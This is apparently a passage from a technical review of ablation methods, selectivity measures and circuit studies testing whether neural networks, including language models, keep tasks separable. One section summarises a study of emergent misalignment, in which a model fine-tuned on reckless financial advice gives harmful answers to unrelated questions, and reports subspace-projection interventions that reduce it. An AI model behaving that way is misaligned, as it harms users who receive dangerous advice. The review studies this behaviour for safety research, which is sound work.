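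In their reply, Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no reason to expect the directions in which a network's activations vary to be orthogonal to those that later layers ignore. A faithful representation will therefore usually have a part that later layers ignore, which they see as a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the distinction between the misleading and faithful directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the place of the faithful one. But they argue that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, which have been found to do different jobs.

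The two groups also disagree about the experiments. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also note that the measure of the correct name's lead can change a lot without affecting the answer. If two names have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, lowering the first to 0.5025 reduces this measure by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component that removes half of the lead is important. The dispute is a reason to check how much of any damage from ablation depends on unread variation.

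### Double dissociation and its critics

A high SI for every task is a form of double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues call the gold standard for showing that a system is modular.

A perfect double dissociation can arise without separate modules, even with only two coordinates. Suppose addition succeeds if 2h₁ + h₂ is at least 2, multiplication succeeds if h₁ + 2h₂ is at least 2, and h = (1, 1). Both scores are 3. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the addition score to 1 and the multiplication score to 2, so addition fails and multiplication still succeeds. Setting h₂ to zero does the reverse, although both tasks use both coordinates. The sharing is visible in the scores, because the score of the task that still succeeds also falls by a third each time.

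Gradient-based ablation does better here than removing single units. Addition's gradient direction is (2, 1)/√5, and projecting it out lowers addition's score to 0 and the other task's to 0.6, so both tasks fail. With a wider margin, the other task could still pass despite its lower score.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a similar pattern in a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading to the meanings harmed abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a feedback loop that settled noisy patterns into familiar meanings harmed concrete words more. Yet the network had no separate module for either kind of word. Plaut also examined many lesions of equal severity and found that individual cases could be misleading, which is another reason to repeat an ablation in several networks.

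A defender of lesion studies can reply that the dissociation did detect real specialisation, because the two sets of connections had different functions and abstract and concrete words depended on them to different degrees. The mistake would be to name each set after the words that its loss harmed most. Likewise, a high SI in directional ablation can be evidence that two tasks use a site differently without showing that each has its own circuit.

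Jonas and Kording's experiment on the microprocessor supports the same distinction, since even the transistors that only one game needed had general functions. A video game may be a poor choice of task, because it combines thousands of simpler operations. Testing single instructions, such as adding or comparing two numbers, would come closer to the chip's real divisions, but researchers can choose such tests only if they already have some idea of what those divisions are. Addition and multiplication modulo 97 look like elementary tasks, but a network that works with sines and cosines may divide them into quite different steps.

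Saha and colleagues provide some evidence for the lesion approach. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared three pairs of tasks that should share different amounts of computation. The table gives the highest double-dissociation score for each pair, in networks with two types of unit.

| Pair of tasks | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| No shared computation expected | 0.704 | 0.472 |
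| One task is the other plus a memory delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Same comparison, but one task must also ignore some inputs | 0.048 | 0.002 |

Strong dissociations appeared only where the researchers expected the tasks to share nothing. This is limited support because there was only one pair of each kind, and the expectations came from analyzing the tasks, not the networks. The double-dissociation score requires selective damage in both directions. In the memory pair, removing the memory might harm only the task with the delay, while removing the comparison would harm both tasks. The score would then be zero, but a separate SI for each ablation would show the asymmetry.

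## Evidence on task specificity in language models

Language models are far larger than the arithmetic networks and learn many different tasks from ordinary text, so they may separate tasks differently, or not at all. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 offer related evidence, four on language models and two on transformers trained on artificial data. None derives its directions from the covariance of a task's loss gradients, so none replicates the gradient-based test.

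Three of the studies remove directions, and the other three mainly remove components, such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks or single neurons. Only removing directions tests whether tasks are separable in activation space, because two tasks can share every component and still use orthogonal directions. For example, a feed-forward block might write the vector (3, 2) to the residual stream, where addition uses the first coordinate and multiplication the second. Switching off the block would ruin both tasks, but projecting out (1, 0) would ruin only addition.

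### A double dissociation in the middle layers

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports selective damage to each of two abilities in small transformers with 128-dimensional activations. In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of a loaded die, and the network predicts the next roll. Three dice produce 90% of the training sequences, and many rarer dice produce the rest. The network can recognise one of the three common dice or estimate an unfamiliar die's odds from the rolls so far. The other two experiments use Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and linear regression problems.

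The first subspace contains the task vectors of the three common tasks. A task vector is the average activation for one task minus the average over all three. The second subspace comes from an optimisation on the rarer tasks, which searched only among directions orthogonal to the task vectors. The paper then changes each activation to

h′ = h − γPh

where P projects onto the chosen subspace. Plain removal has γ = 1, but the paper uses a γ above 1 for the second subspace and gives the same formula for the first. With γ = 2, a component of 3 becomes −3. This amplified suppression can reverse a signal instead of just deleting it.

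Seeing the sequence so far normally lowers the network's loss. The table shows how much each intervention raised the loss, as a percentage of that reduction. At 100%, the network gains nothing from the context.

| Experiment | Subspace suppressed | Damage on common tasks | Damage on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211.1% | 12.1% |
| Dice | Orthogonal subspace | 4.0% | 95.8% |
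| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132.0% | 13.1% |
| Markov chains | Orthogonal subspace | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Regression | Orthogonal subspace | 3.0% | 85.4% |

For these figures, the selectivity index (SI) would range from 0.82 to 1.02. The value above 1 comes from the slight improvement in the fifth row. As a control for the orthogonal subspace, the paper reports the effect of suppressing random subspaces of the same rank that were also orthogonal to the task vectors. The average damage over five draws was only 1.9 to 3.0%.

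The amplification makes these results hard to compare with plain removal. Losing everything the context provides should produce a deficit of about 100%, so a deficit of 211% suggests that the intervention also fed the network something misleading, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The random subspaces matched the rank of the optimised one but not necessarily its share of the activation. The dissociation is also between two ways of inferring a task rather than between two tasks, so it leaves open whether the network could lose one common die and keep the other two.

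The result depends on the layer. The figures are averages over layers 1–4 of six for the dice (counting from 0), 2–4 of six for the Markov chains and 9–12 of sixteen for regression, chosen because the task vectors explained the activations best there. The dissociation disappears in the last layers, where, according to the paper, a prediction signal shared by both modes dominates. If the second subspace was constructed in the same way at those layers, it was still orthogonal to the task vectors, even though the damage was not selective.

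The arithmetic networks may show the opposite pattern, with the highest scores near their separate readout heads. The transformers, by contrast, use one output layer for every prediction, as language models do. High scores near separate readout heads are therefore a poor guide to the scores near a language model's output.

Activations on unfamiliar sequences stayed largely inside the task-vector subspace when the network had trained on few rare tasks, and moved out of it only when the network had trained on many. This change occurred when a fixed total amount of data was divided among the rare tasks. It did not occur, over the range that could be tested, when the amount of data for each rare task was kept fixed as the number of tasks grew.

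The paper also examined 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were simple operations on words, such as translating English into French or giving an antonym, and unfamiliar versions of them made an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. Activations on the unfamiliar versions were nearly orthogonal to the subspace of the ordinary tasks. The study did not remove any directions from these models, and the paper describes the evidence as observational. The evidence concerns only geometric separability, and chance alone could produce such near-orthogonality.

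### Near-orthogonal directions without selective damage

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* intervenes in a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. One experiment tested whether the model's general disposition to be harmful could be removed without affecting its ability to portray a bad character.

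The disposition direction was the difference between the model's activations when it read the same response after two instructions, one describing a misaligned assistant and the other an aligned one. A second contrast, between quoting a villain and quoting a neutral character, gave a subspace for the portrayal ability. Projecting this subspace out of the disposition direction left 0.986 to 0.994 of the direction (the residual fraction) at the three layers tested.

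These figures are weaker evidence of separability than they appear, because the model's activation space has 5,120 dimensions. A random direction in that space would keep about 99.8% of its squared length after ten other directions were removed. The disposition direction therefore probably overlapped with the portrayal subspace slightly more than a random direction would have.

The author used writer projection to remove the remaining direction from six weight matrices in three layers. He or she measured damage as the fall in a margin, which is the log-probability of one fixed continuation minus that of another. For the disposition, the margin compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. The portrayal ability was measured with a separate set of prompts.

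| Direction removed | Fall in disposition margin | Fall in portrayal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition, with portrayal projected out | 0.233 | 0.460 |
| Leading portrayal direction | 0.048 | 0.799 |

The edit aimed at disposition did more damage to portrayal, the ability it was supposed to spare. The paper defines selectivity as the fall in the targeted measure minus the fall in the other, which gives −0.227, with an interval from −0.838 to 0.347. The same falls would give an SI of −0.33. Removing the leading portrayal direction was quite selective, with an SI of 0.89 for portrayal. If these estimates are accurate, the separation is one-sided, because the model can lose some of its ability to portray a villain while keeping its disposition, but the edit aimed at disposition did not spare portrayal.

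Before the projection, the disposition direction had lowered the disposition margin by 0.424. Removing the roughly 1% of the direction that overlapped with portrayal nearly halved that effect. The difference may be noise, but an overlap that small can matter if the model relies on the shared part more than on the rest.

The interval is too wide to rule out selectivity. The 195 rows for the disposition come from only 75 prompts, and the 120 rows for portrayal come from 24 items. With one value per prompt, the selectivity was −0.30 and the interval was even wider. This wider interval extends beyond the range that the author had set in advance as practically zero. The experiment did not find causal separability, but this does not show that the two behaviours are inseparable.

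The removal was also incomplete, because the model's other layers could still write along the direction. A related experiment removed a twelve-dimensional persona subspace from the same six matrices and then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what this recovered lay inside the removed subspace. Adding the direction to the activations still induced misaligned answers, and the dose required was 0.15, the same as in the unedited model.

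### Removing the directions during and after training

The same paper also projected the persona subspace directly out of the activations at the three layers, and the effects were much larger. Without projection, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made the model give misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. Projecting out the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers gave a rate of 27.5%.

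The projection also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, reducing the rate of reckless advice within the training domain from 90.2% to zero. This suggests that the projection was not selective at all, but both measurements used the same alignment scale, so anything that made the answers more aligned in general would lower both rates. The paper does not independently test whether the model could still portray a bad adviser when asked to.

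Removal after training had a smaller effect. Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model while it generated answers reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%, whereas projecting out a random subspace gave 28.2%. The effect may have been smaller because the trained model can also express the disposition through directions other than the ones it developed through, or because the intervention was weaker when applied only during generation.

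The random control was a single draw, repeated over three training runs, and removed a much smaller share of the activation than the persona projection did. The author acknowledges that the comparison cannot show whether the effect is specific to these directions or would follow from removing any directions the model uses heavily.

Preventing the weight updates from writing along the persona subspace had almost no effect. With this restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The activation and weight experiments trained different sets of weight matrices, so they are not exactly comparable. But they show that a subspace can be important in the activations even when restricting weight updates along it has little effect.

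### Several functions inside one attention head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate directions within the components of GPT-2 small. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrices of each attention head and feed-forward layer into rank-one parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. They then trained a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each part, to reproduce the model's predictions while keeping as few parts as possible.

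Ahmad and colleagues tested three tasks: choosing the correct name from two, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. For most matrices, the masked model replaced a discarded part's contribution with that part's contribution on a similar prompt that has a different answer. For the matrices that determine where a head attends, they removed the part without replacing its contribution.

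| Task | Parts discarded | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The KL divergence is zero when the masked and full models predict the same probabilities. Ahmad and colleagues report that keeping the largest singular values, or a random selection of parts, gave worse matches. They describe the pruning's effect as minimal, which fits the pronoun task but not the year task, where the exact match was 0.33. If exact match means giving the same answer as the full model, some of the mismatched answers could still be correct, since many later years are valid.

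One head, the sixth in layer 9 (counting from 0), appeared to perform several functions along different directions. Activations along its seventh singular direction averaged 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words describing actions. The 28th direction responded strongly to names, often more on their first mention, while the first direction responded almost only to the first token of the sequence. Removing the whole head would combine the effects of removing each function.

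That makes a case for studying directions instead of components, but it doesn't show that tasks are separable. Singular vectors of a matrix are orthogonal by construction, and the three functions were identified from patterns of activation, not from selective damage. The masks show which parts are sufficient for each task, but they don't test whether removing one task's parts spares another task. Masks that keep about 9%, 5% and 3% of the parts could share no parts, or the largest could contain the other two.

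Ahmad and colleagues provide some causal evidence for individual directions. In the pronoun task, they changed the activation along directions associated with "he" and "she" and report that this flipped the model's predictions with perfect accuracy. They still regard each direction's causal role in the model's overall behaviour as unsettled.

### Shared components and more specific neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes closest to a damage matrix for language models. It tests five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying the right name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the paper scores every component by its estimated contribution to the answer and selects the top 10%. A task's circuit consists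 of the components selected on at least half of the prompts. The paper then sets the outputs of these components to zero and measures accuracy on 200 other prompts.

They summarise the damage with a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. The gap compares entries in a column of the damage matrix, while the SI compares entries in a row, so the two can disagree. For example, if removing addition's circuit ruins every task and removing any other circuit does little, addition has a large specificity gap but an SI near zero.

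| Parts removed | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG and RelP are two methods of estimating how much each part of a model contributes to a task. With either method, removing a task's own component circuit reduced its accuracy little more than removing another task's circuit did. For most tasks, removing these circuits did more damage than removing random sets with the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, so the circuits did matter, but to several tasks at once. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

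For most tasks, removing only the components that belonged to that task's circuit and not to another's damaged other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components exclusive to it eliminated 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, for an SI of about 0.58. Arithmetic may therefore be unusually easy to isolate, and results from arithmetic networks may not extend to other abilities.

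Removing neurons caused more task-specific damage than removing components, except in the name task, where removing the task's own neurons had no effect. But a task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, compared with 78 to 89% of the components. The circuit's neurons are therefore a small, recurring part of what the model uses, and the rest varies from prompt to prompt.

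The study also tested sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma 2 2B. Removing a feature is closer to removing a direction, because each feature adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the reconstructed activation. The average specificity gap for features was 28.3% of the original accuracy, similar to the 29.7% for neurons in the same model, while components showed no gap. This is preliminary evidence that directions can be more specific than the components that write them. However, the features varied between prompts almost as much as the neurons did.

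*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* found that removing components did more selective damage in a transformer with 415.7 million parameters trained only on synthetic proofs. Some tasks required one rule of logic, and others combined several. The circuit for a combined task has a part, called the bridge, that does not appear in the circuits for its simpler tasks. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, removing the bridge lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or above.

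This result is a single dissociation, since the bridge is needed to combine the rules but not to apply them separately. The reverse dissociation would be surprising, because the combined tasks depend on the simpler ones. The experiment used one training seed, and its matched controls gave mixed results.

### Changing the extraction rule or the metric

The proof study also shows that the way ties are broken can make two models appear to share important attention heads. It compared the ten most important heads in the model just described with the ten in a model without the restriction on weights. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either list, was 0.666 on successfully solved prompts. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke the ties by taking heads in numerical order. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although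 the extracted circuits and the scores were unchanged.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that, at the component level, the choice of attribution method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Both methods still led to the conclusion that components are less specific than neurons.

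In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) applied the same procedure to the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion at a time. In the greater-than task, a prompt gives the year something began and the century it ended, and the model must complete the end year with two digits that make it later than the start year. Xu selected the five attention heads whose attention patterns best fitted the task and replaced their outputs with the average over the prompts.

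| Model | Change in accuracy, selected heads | Average change, ten random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −69 points | 0.0 |
| OLMo 1B | −1 point | 0.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −5 points | 0.0 |

The random sets contained the same number of heads from the same layers. The three models responded very differently to the same procedure. OLMo may still have a circuit for the task, since Xu may have chosen the wrong heads from the attention patterns. In OLMoE, the most damaging group for this task was the heads that attend to the previous token, a general function that other tasks also depend on. These figures measure only self-damage, so even the 69-point loss in Pythia is not evidence of selectivity.

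In the name task, a typical prompt mentions two people, then describes one giving something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Xu removed the heads in OLMoE that attend to the giver's name, which is the wrong answer. Accuracy rose by about half a point, but the margin between the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

Using too few random controls can also distort a result. Removing the corresponding heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing one random set of heads from the same layers raised it by 5. Xu describes the contrast between the two as essentially infinite. Across ten random sets, however, the average loss was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Removing the selected heads therefore lowered accuracy by 4.8 times the random average.

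Pythia's results on the name task suggest that the model has a backup mechanism. Removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. Accuracy actually fell by 53 points, leaving the model with a slight preference for the wrong name. An experimenter who ran only the first ablation would have concluded that the heads attending to the right name reduced accuracy.
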